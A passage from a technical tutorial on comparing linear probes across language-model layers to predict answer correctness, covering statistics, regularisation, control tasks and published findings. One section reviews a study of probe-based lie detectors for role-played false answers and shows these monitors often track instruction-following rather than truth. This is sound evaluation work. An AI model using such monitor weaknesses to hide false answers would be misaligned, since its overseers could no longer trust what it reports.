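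A researcher can also average over positions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, averages the activations over all the response tokens at each layer. Whether this helps depends on how widely the signal is spread. Suppose that one of n tokens carries a signal of size s, and that every token has independent noise of size σ. A probe on that token has a signal-to-noise ratio of s/σ, while averaging gives

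(s/n) / (σ/√n) = s / (σ√n)

With 25 tokens, the average is five times worse, unless all 25 carry the same signal, in which case it is five times better. Averaging could also change how the probe's accuracy varies across layers, because information often starts at particular words and reaches the last token only after several layers. An average that includes those words could pick up the signal at an earlier layer than a probe on the last token.

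Token position can also have little effect on which layer is best. In the Mrykhin and Malykh experiments, moving the probe from the end of the prompt to the end of the answer left the median best layer unchanged in the two smaller models and shifted it from 53 to 57 in the largest.

### Later layers cannot hold more information

Over all token positions together, layer 30 can't hold more information about correctness than an earlier layer, even if a probe scores better at layer 30. Let S(ℓ) be the activations at every position after layer ℓ, and let Y be the correctness label. The mutual information I(Y; S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. If the model is right half the time, that uncertainty is 1 bit, so I(Y; S) is at most 1 bit.

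The model computes S(ℓ+1) from S(ℓ) and nothing else, apart from its fixed weights. Anything that someone could work out from S(ℓ+1) they could also work out from S(ℓ), by first running the next layer themselves. So

I(Y; S(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; S(ℓ))

This is the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio cited as part of their motivation for linear probes. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the model's answer, and each question has a fixed reference answer, so the prompt also determines the label. The embeddings of all the prompt's tokens therefore already contain all the information needed to determine the label. An observer with unlimited computing power could extract it by running the whole model and grading the answer.

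The inequality doesn't apply to a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. If all prompts end in the same token, that token's embedding holds 0 bits of information about the label, but the vector at that position after layer 1 can hold more.

In theory, almost all of this increase may happen by layer 1. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under mild conditions different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same last-token vector at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after layer 1 and 0.620 after the last layer. If every prompt has its own vector after layer 1, that vector identifies the prompt,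 and the prompt determines the label. The last prompt token would then hold the full bit from layer 1 onwards.

No probe could use the information in this way, because it would need to detect minute differences between vectors, identify the exact question and determine whether the model answers it correctly. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 short prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, but they used the activations at every position. They left an efficient method that uses only the last token to future work.

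### Usable information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used a similar argument to question what probing can show. They assumed that each word in each sentence has a unique vector, which implies that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A researcher who wants to measure this information should use the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it. But we would learn about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the model's representations. A perfect probe for correctness would predict which questions the model gets right, and would do so equally well at every layer whose vectors identify the prompt.

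Their experiments also showed that real probes are imperfect. They trained neural networks to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from either the language model BERT or a simpler method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors take context into account, so in theory they cannot contain less information about parts of speech. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five languages. In Basque, the estimate was 0.06 bits lower, which Pimentel and colleagues attributed to the limits of training on finite data.

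They recommended studying "ease of extraction" instead, and said that they knew of no attempt to define it, with one possible exception. This was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the actual label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore X. Suppose the model is right half the time and the best linear probe always gives the actual label a probability of 0.9. Then H_V(Y) is 1 bit, H_V(Y | X) is 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits.

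Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but if V contains only linear predictors, it measures the information a linear probe can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a label stored in a highly nonlinear form can then have high mutual information but low usable information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so with unlimited computing power the two are equally informative, but a reader learns far more from the decrypted version. Similarly, a model's layers can make information easier for a linear probe to use. If the computation uses only the vector h at one position, though, it has to be nonlinear. Multiplying h by a matrix M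 adds no information the probe can use, because w · (Mh) equals (Mᵀw) · h, which is another linear probe on h.

### A case with two features

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Let a be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and let b be +1 if the model is about to answer yes and −1 if it is about to answer no. Assume that a and b are independent and that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model is right when a and b match, that is, when ab = +1.

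At layer 10, the activations are (a, b). A linear probe gives each case the score w₁a + w₂b, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

| a | b | ab | Model's answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | correct | w₁ + w₂ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | correct | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | incorrect | w₁ − w₂ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | incorrect | −(w₁ − w₂) |

Whenever the probe ranks a correct case above an incorrect one, reversing the signs of a and b in both cases gives a pair that it ranks in the wrong order. The probe therefore ranks equal numbers of pairs correctly and incorrectly, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

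Suppose layer 20 holds (a, b, ab). A probe that reads only the third number scores every correct case +1 and every incorrect case −1, so its AUROC is 1. Layer 20 has no more information than layer 10, since ab can be computed from a and b, but the linearly usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1. A feed-forward network could compute ab in one small step, because ab = |a + b| − 1.

If a later layer then erases the third number, layer 30 holds only (a, b) again and the probe's AUROC returns to 0.5. The later layer therefore looks better in a comparison of layers 10 and 20, but the earlier one looks better in a comparison of layers 20 and 30, even though all three layers hold the full bit of information about whether the answer is correct.

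Real models may also erase features. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B add vectors that point partly against the existing residual stream. They interpret this as erasing features, but caution that this reading may not fully hold if models store many features in overlapping directions. Late layers can also become less useful to simple methods. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's activations on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training objective. It may still contain all the information about the input, since Nikolaou and colleagues could tell all their prompts apart there.

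Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at each layer shows whether this happens in practice. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared them for three models on four datasets and found almost identical depth profiles. If those models encoded correctness in products like ab, the nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, did not detect it either.

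*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used linear and attention probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions, not whether that answer was correct. The linear probe identified the answer 32% of the time at its best layer, while the attention probe reached 88%. The attention probe reached only 28% when trained on random labels, so it was not simply learning the task by itself. An attention probe can combine information from many tokens, which may explain much of its advantage.

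A difference in AUROC between early and late layers therefore reflects how well a linear probe can predict correctness from each layer at the chosen token. If a probe scores 0.65 at layer 3 and 0.80 at layer 30, correctness is easier to predict with a linear classifier at layer 30, but the information needed to predict it may already be present at layer 3.

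## How to run a fair comparison between early and late layers

A probe can score higher at layer 30 than at layer 3 for reasons that have little to do with the model. The penalty on the probe's weights may have less effect at layer 30, or the researcher may have picked that layer because it did best on the test questions. The procedure below guards against such problems. It assumes that the probe uses the activation at the last prompt token and that the label marks whether the model's greedy answer is correct.

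1. State the hypothesis and the bands before seeing any scores. For example, the hypothesis could be that the mean AUROC over the last quarter of the layers differs from the mean over the first quarter.
2. Collect one answer per question and grade it. A difference of 0.03 between the bands will probably need more than 1,000 graded answers, as the worked example below shows.
3. Run each prompt through the model once and save the activations of every layer during that forward pass. Stop recording before the model starts its answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study covered in the next section, had to fix code that kept recording and let output tokens leak into the data.
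4. Split the data by question, so that no question appears in both the training and the test data. Closely related questions should also stay together. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, holds out whole groups of texts from the same source.
5. Standardise each layer separately. Subtract the mean of each activation and divide by its standard deviation, using only the training questions to calculate both.
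6. Tune the penalty separately for each layer. Divide the training questions into inner folds, try several penalties, and keep the one with the best average score on the inner folds left out of training.
7. Score every layer on the same held-out questions. Add a text-only baseline, which uses only the question's wording, and a cross-model baseline, which uses another model's activations (a later section covers both).
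8. Report the difference between the bands with a 95% interval that takes account of the shared questions.
9. Repeat the comparison on other datasets and other models.

### Activation size and the penalty

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activations usually grow with depth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this growth inevitable in models that normalise the input to each part of a layer and then add the output back. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L after L layers, because the squared lengths add up. Growth is faster if the new vectors tend to point the same way as the existing stream, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) suggests they do early in training.

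This matters because logistic regression usually minimises

prediction error + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the activations at layer 30 are the same as those at layer 3, but c times larger. The probe at layer 30 can produce the same scores with weights c times smaller, which makes its penalty c² times smaller. By the √L estimate, c² is 30/3, or 10. The same λ therefore restrains the layer 3 probe ten times as strongly. With plenty of data, this could hold the early probe back. With little data, the weaker penalty could instead let the late probe overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in the training questions.

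Standardising removes the difference in size, but one λ may still not suit every layer, because the signal can be spread over more activations in some layers than in others. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses inner folds to select one of five penalties, the strongest of which is 10,000 times the weakest. A difference-of-class-means probe has no penalty to tune, and its AUROC stays the same if a whole layer is multiplied by a constant.

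### Too few examples for the number of dimensions

A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With fewer training examples than that, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a plan to select a layer by how well a probe fitted the data. With 26 data points and 4,096 dimensions, the fit was perfect at every layer, so fit could not be used to choose one.

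Testing on held-out questions reveals this kind of overfitting, but the size of the training set can still affect the depth profile. Bhandari and colleagues tried a third linear method, linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for correlations between activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, increasing the training set from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples raised the best test AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 and moved the best layer from 14 to 16. Other linear probes may be less sensitive to training set size, because this method estimates 4.7 million variances and covariances.

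One remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the activations with a smaller number of directions along which they vary most. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used it on probes that detect whether a short text involves ambition. Their accuracies for Llama-3-8B depended on how many dimensions the probe received:

| Layer | 20 dimensions | 40 | 80 | All 4,096 |
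|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

Layer 1 is two points ahead of layer 15 with 80 dimensions, but ten points behind with all of them. Using the same number of dimensions for every layer can therefore favor some layers over others. It's safer to tune that number for each layer in the inner folds too, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does for correctness probes.

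### An interval for the difference

Suppose the test set contains 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases, and that the AUROC is 0.75 for an early layer and 0.72 for a late one. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, the Hanley–McNeil formula, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and incorrect cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). This gives standard errors of about 0.015 for the early layer and 0.016 for the late one.

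Both probes score the same questions, so their errors are related. If the test set happens to contain many questions that are easy to classify, both AUROCs will be too high, and much of this error cancels out when we subtract one from the other. With a correlation of r between the two estimates,

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

If r is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.012, and the 95% interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.012. Leaving out the correlation term would treat the two probes as if they had been tested on different questions.

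| Test cases | Calculation | SE of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | paired | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.054 |
| 1,000 | unpaired | 0.022 | −0.014 to 0.074 |
| 200 | paired | 0.027 | −0.023 to 0.083 |
| 200 | unpaired | 0.050 | −0.068 to 0.128 |

With 1,000 cases, only the paired interval excludes zero. With 200 cases, half of them correct, even the paired interval includes zero, so the same difference of 0.03 would not show which layer is better. If the measured difference were exactly 0.03, the paired interval would just exclude zero with about 630 cases. But measured differences vary by chance, so a study needs about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03.

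In practice, r is unknown, but the bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of it. The researcher randomly samples questions with replacement to make a sample the size of the original test set, calculates both AUROCs on it, and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses 10,000 samples of whole questions, with the same samples for both probes in a comparison. When bands are compared, each sample gives the mean AUROC of each band and the difference between them.

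The bootstrap should also resample related questions as a group. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a protein model, resampling families of similar proteins instead of single proteins roughly doubled the width of the confidence intervals. Grouping questions about the same person or town could have a similar effect.

This calculation is still needed when a study repeats the random split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports a mean AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 splits, but every split reuses the same 444 programming tasks. The Hanley–McNeil formula, applied to the 178 tasks the model solved and the 266 it failed, gives roughly ± 0.035. The ± 0.008 is the uncertainty in the average over random splits of these tasks, and a different set of 444 tasks could produce a mean well outside that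 range.

### The best of 32 layers

Researchers often report the layer with the highest test score. Each score contains some random error, and the highest score tends to have a positive error. If all 32 layers had the same true AUROC and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 0.016, the highest score would exceed the true AUROC by about 0.033 on average. Real layers share most of their error, which reduces this excess. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, the excess would be about 0.010.

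Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the excess in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for properties of words, such as the last letter. For each test fold, they selected a layer using the other folds and compared its accuracy with that of the best layer overall. The best layer's accuracy was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Those differences are small if the claim is only that a probe can read a property, but 0.019 is more than half of the 0.03 gap in the worked example.

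Selecting the best layer within each band does not fully solve the problem, because the best score is inflated more when the layers differ more. Late layers may be nearly identical, since Csordás and colleagues measured small contributions from most of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Eight such layers offer fewer chances of a lucky score than eight distinct ones, so this selection could favour the early band.

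A researcher who needs a single layer can choose it fairly with nested cross-validation, selecting both the layer and the penalty in the inner folds and using the outer test questions once. In the programming study, this procedure selected layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The other five candidate layers accounted for the remaining 13. The average inner-fold AUROCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so there is little reason to call any of these layers the best. The study recorded only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so it offers no comparison with early layers.

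A less demanding option is to report results under several rules for choosing the layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses three: the best layer for each model and writing style, the layer with the best average over all styles, and the layer that did best on textbook-style questions alone. Only the last rule does not depend on scores from the other styles.

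Neighbouring layers are also not independent evidence. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), which uses language-model layers to analyse brain recordings, notes that adjacent layers are so similar that a real effect should change smoothly with depth. A single high point between two low ones is therefore more likely to be noise. And if all eight layers in the late band beat all eight in the early band, that is not eight separate confirmations. When the errors of eight layers have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their average is only as precise as the average of

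8 / (1 + 7 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent measurements.

### Peak, onset and band average

The same depth profile can favour early, middle or late layers, depending on the summary. Take an invented 12-layer model with these AUROCs:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

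Probe scores peak at layer 7. The onset, defined here as the first layer of a run above 0.65, is layer 2. Scores average 0.66 over layers 1–3 and 0.70 over layers 10–12, which favours the late band. All three results are correct, but only the band averages compare how well early and late layers predict correctness.

The peak layer is also unreliable when the curve is this flat. Layers 4 to 9 score within 0.02 of each other, so a new sample of questions could easily put the peak at layer 5 or layer 8.

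The estimated onset of a signal depends on how many consecutive layers must be above the threshold. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20. Each layer's noise had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous layer's. A rule requiring three consecutive layers placed the onset at layer 1, because correlated noise can stay high across several layers. Requiring five correctly placed it at layer 20, although the 95% interval still ran from layer 0 to layer 22.

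In a test on a real 48-layer protein model with shuffled labels, any detected onset was a false alarm. Requiring only one layer above the threshold produced a false alarm in about 70% of runs, compared with 12% to 17% for three consecutive layers and 4% to 7% for five. The right number of consecutive layers for a language model depends on how many layers it has and how strongly they correlate, so the researcher should calibrate that number with shuffled labels instead of copying the five used here.

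A difference in signal strength can also look like a difference in timing. Suppose the AUROC starts rising from 0.5 after layer 5 on two datasets, by 0.03 per layer on one and 0.01 per layer on the other. It reaches 0.65 at layer 10 on the first and at layer 20 on the second, even though both signals begin at the same depth.

With the true labels, the protein model exceeded the threshold at every layer, so the onset could not distinguish between the groups of proteins in the study. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned a second measure for this situation, the first layer where the score reaches

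score(first layer) + 0.9 × [highest score − score(first layer)]

This ranged from layer 14 to layer 22 across the four groups. In the invented profile above, the score reaches 90% of its gain over layer 1 at layer 5. The measure works even if every layer is above chance, but any error in the highest score affects it.

Band averages are the better choice for the main test because they don't require searching for a best layer or a threshold. They can hide a narrow peak inside a band and they leave out the middle layers, so it's worth also plotting probe performance at every layer.

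Acharya and colleagues' experiment shows why the bands can be more informative than the peak. They compared a prompt that asks about a word's letters with one that only mentions the word. The difference in probe accuracy between the two prompts grew with model size in the late band (the second half of the layers) but not in the early band (the first quarter). A peak over all layers would have mixed an early signal that was similar in every model with a late signal that was stronger in larger models.

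They also caution that their 16 models come from only seven families and are not independent. Four Qwen models that all favour late layers might reflect one company's training methods. To account for this, they resampled whole families when calculating intervals. Making many comparisons can also produce false positives. With six datasets and four models there are 24 differences, and about one of their 95% intervals should exclude zero even if none of the differences is real. A researcher can correct for this, or treat the average of all 24 differences as the main result.

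### Shuffled labels

To check that a probe has learned something real, the researcher can shuffle the correctness labels, train the probe again and repeat this many times. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer when they randomised either the labels or the input text. Bhandari and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles and calculated

p = (1 + number of shuffled AUROCs at least as high as the real one) / 1,001

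so the smallest possible p is about 0.001.

The researcher should apply each shuffle of the correctness labels to every layer. Each shuffle then gives an AUROC for every layer, with realistic correlations between neighbouring layers. The researcher can compare the real peak with the highest AUROC from each shuffle, which accounts for the peak being the best of many layers.

The result also depends on which cases exchange labels. Suppose a study combines two equally large datasets, and the model gets 80% of the questions right on one and 20% on the other. A probe that only recognises the dataset has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling all the labels together breaks the link between dataset and correctness, so this probe easily beats probes trained on the shuffled labels. If the researcher instead shuffles within each dataset, the link remains and those probes also score around 0.80, which shows that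 the original probe has learned nothing else.

Comparing probes with shuffled-label versions can show that early and late layers both contain a signal, but the paired interval is needed to show that one band is better. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes to predict how a 70-billion-parameter model will respond to a prompt. Every tested layer from 4 onwards beats its shuffled versions, yet accuracy still rises from 0.74 at layer 20 to a peak of 0.87 in the later layers.

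### Control tasks

A probe may also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

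| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe on the first layer is slightly more accurate, but the probe on the second is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and helps the probe, so the first layer's small lead may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

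A control for a correctness probe should give the same random label to all questions that share a feature, such as a topic or a template. If each question appears only once and gets its own random label, the probe can't apply anything it memorises to new questions, so the control AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. When labels are assigned by topic, a much higher control AUROC at layer 3 than at layer 30 means the early probe can more easily use topic as a shortcut.

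*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from written reasoning to predict whether inserting a state into another run of the model will succeed. Insertion succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. Two controls test for this. One gives all the states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

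*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high control score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. It describes a probing method that reached 74% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score may instead mean that the activations make word identity easy to read. When comparing layers, it is therefore better to report the real and control scores separately than to rank layers by selectivity alone.

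### When validation favours layers 4 and 5

Even with separate validation questions, a researcher can select a layer that works only on one kind of data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested linear probes that predict whether a model's answer is true, including on false answers the model gave while playing a role. For each probe, they set aside part of its training data and selected the layer with the highest AUROC on that part, choosing the earliest if there was a tie. Most of the selected layers were near the middle of the model, but two probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B used layers 4 and 5, counting from zero.

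They considered these layers unusually early and used layers 22 and 36 for their main results, after selecting them on a separate set of role-play scenarios. They also reported the early layers' AUROCs:

| Test | First probe, layer 4 | First probe, layer 22 | Second probe, layer 5 | Second probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Same system prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
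| True answer is less likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| True answer contradicts the role's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| True answer breaks a format rule | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

In the first test, the true answers come from the model acting as a normal assistant, and the false ones come from the model playing roles such as a flat-earther. In the second test, both kinds of answer come after the role's instructions.

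The first probe could have reached its top validation score at layer 4 without any signal about truth. It was trained on the same factual statements placed after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so only the instruction differed between the two classes. A few layers could be enough to detect that difference, which was also present in the validation data.

The later layers were not reliably better at detecting truth. Several of their scores are far below 0.5, and the score of 0.000 means the probe ranked every false answer above every true one. Those layers contained a strong signal, but it often tracked something other than truth, such as whether the answer followed instructions. The two probes are also weak evidence about early layers in general, since both come from one model and the validation rule had already flagged them as unusual.

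With fixed bands, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single layer, but a shortcut readable only in early layers would still raise the early band's average on data from the same source. To check for this, the researcher can train the probes on one dataset and compare the bands again on another, without retraining.

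## What layer-by-layer measurements have found

In most published results, probe performance starts low, rises through the first half of the model, and then levels off or falls slightly before the end. Late layers therefore usually predict correctness better than early ones, but the best single layer is often in the middle or between there and the end. Researchers have mostly reported the best layer and the shape of the curve instead of comparing a fixed set of early layers with a fixed set of late ones, so the size of the late layers' advantage is uncertain.

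### Weak early layers, then a plateau

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because their probes use the last prompt token to predict whether the model's own greedy answer will be right. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for comparing layers and tested difference-of-means probes on them with three-fold cross-validation. Across the six models, probes on early layers generally performed poorly, and AUROC levelled off about halfway through the layers.

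They then used other TriviaQA questions to train a probe at each model's best layer, and tested it on several datasets without retraining. The table shows the AUROC on trivia, simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. The paper numbers layers from zero, so layer 14 is the fifteenth.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | TriviaQA | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
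|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.47 | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 0.82 | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 0.96 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

The best layers range from 0.47 to 0.96 of the model's depth, but where scores plateau, very small differences determine which layer is best. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on layers 14 and 16 scored 0.802 and 0.803 on TriviaQA. The 70B model's peak at layer 76 therefore doesn't mean its signal appears only near the end.

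On GSM8K, the probes performed close to chance, and more training questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. But the same probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, so the presence of numbers can't fully explain the poor results. A more likely explanation is that GSM8K problems take several steps to solve, and the model has not written any of them by the last prompt token.

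The best layer also depended on the questions. For simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's best layer moved towards the middle, to layer 32, which had an AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.835 at layer 76. For questions about which country a city is in, Llama 3.1 8B's best layer moved almost to the end, to layer 30, which had an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.732 at layer 14.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also shows that how probe performance changes with depth depends on the label, here within a single model, Qwen3-1.7B. Probe accuracy for correctness peaked in the middle of the network. A label based on the model's knowledge cutoff was easy to predict from the early layers onward. The probe that separated refusals from wrong answers improved up to the last layer, where its AUROC was 0.94. For correctness on obscure questions, layers across nearly the whole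 network scored within one standard deviation of the peak, and the paper makes no claim about depth for those questions.

### Model size, training and task

Cho and colleagues probed eleven models from five families using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes predict whether a supplied answer is true from the model's activations at the answer's last token, so their layer-by-layer results describe how a model processes a finished answer, not how it anticipates its own.

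| Models | Sizes | Depth of best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 0.56, 0.46, 0.53 | 0.93, 0.97, 0.92 |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 0.61, 0.75, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. This holds when comparing the three GPT-2 models with the other eight, but those eight show no clear trend among themselves. In the Qwen models, the best layer is deeper at 7B than at 1.5B.

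The number of layers can't explain the contrast either. The largest of the three GPT-2 models has 36 layers and peaks at the last, while the 1B Llama model has 16 and peaks just past the middle. Training could also explain the contrast, because every model below 1B in the study is a base model, trained only to continue text, while every larger one was also trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of this training and model size.

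Mrykhin and Malykh found the opposite order in their three Qwen3 models, where the best layer was deepest in the largest model. The best depth also varied by task. When the probe read the activations before the answer, the median best depth was 0.58 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.83 for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. When it read them at the end of the answer, the medians were 0.68, 0.69 and 0.89.

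Each of these medians comes from only three models, and not all of the models had a usable signal. On MedQA, the linear probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.514 at the end of the answer, even at the layer that scored best on validation questions. That is so close to guessing that the choice of layer is mostly chance, yet it counts as much towards the median as the other two models' layers.

### When the signal appears: recall and reasoning

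If a model can look up a fact in a few layers but needs many more to work through a problem, probes might detect likely failure in earlier layers on recall questions. Ghosh and colleagues preregistered this hypothesis and the rule for judging it before running the experiment. They also predicted that the signal would appear earlier in larger models.

The experiments used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three sets each of recall questions and mathematics problems. Two recall sets came from PopQA, one about popular subjects and one about obscure ones, and the third came from SimpleQA, which has short, deliberately difficult questions. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and from the easy and hard levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and set had 500 questions.

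The probes were trained to predict whether the model's answers to a question agreed with each other, not whether they were correct. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for that model and task, and "consistent" otherwise. A question would therefore be labelled "consistent" if the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The probes were logistic regressions on the model's activations at the last prompt token, before it generated anything.

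The preregistered test used five depths: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The onset was the first depth at which AUROC reached 0.65. On average, onsets came 13.6 percentage points later for mathematics than for recall, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.3. The test passed, but Ghosh and colleagues judged the result fragile. The grid was coarse, and every onset fell at 25%, 50% or 75%. A permutation test, which checks how often shuffling the task types would produce a gap this large, gave p = 0.052. Removing two GSM8K results with onsets at 75% cut the gap to 6.1 points.

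They then measured 21 depths, from 0% to 100% in 5% steps, and required two consecutive depths to reach 0.65. They chose this rule before running the new measurements but after seeing the first results, so the follow-up was not preregistered. In the 24 combinations that passed their checks, the mean onset was 6.8% for recall and 28.1% for mathematics, a gap of 21.3 percentage points (interval 9.7 to 33.1; permutation test p = 0.004). Larger models did not have reliably earlier onsets.

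Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Each AUROC below is the mean over the models for one task, calculated from the individual results. The text-only baseline uses the words in the question, with more weight on rarer ones.

| Task | Onset depths (%) | Probe at onset | Text-only baseline | Probe at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular subjects | 5, 5, 5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
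| PopQA, obscure subjects | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
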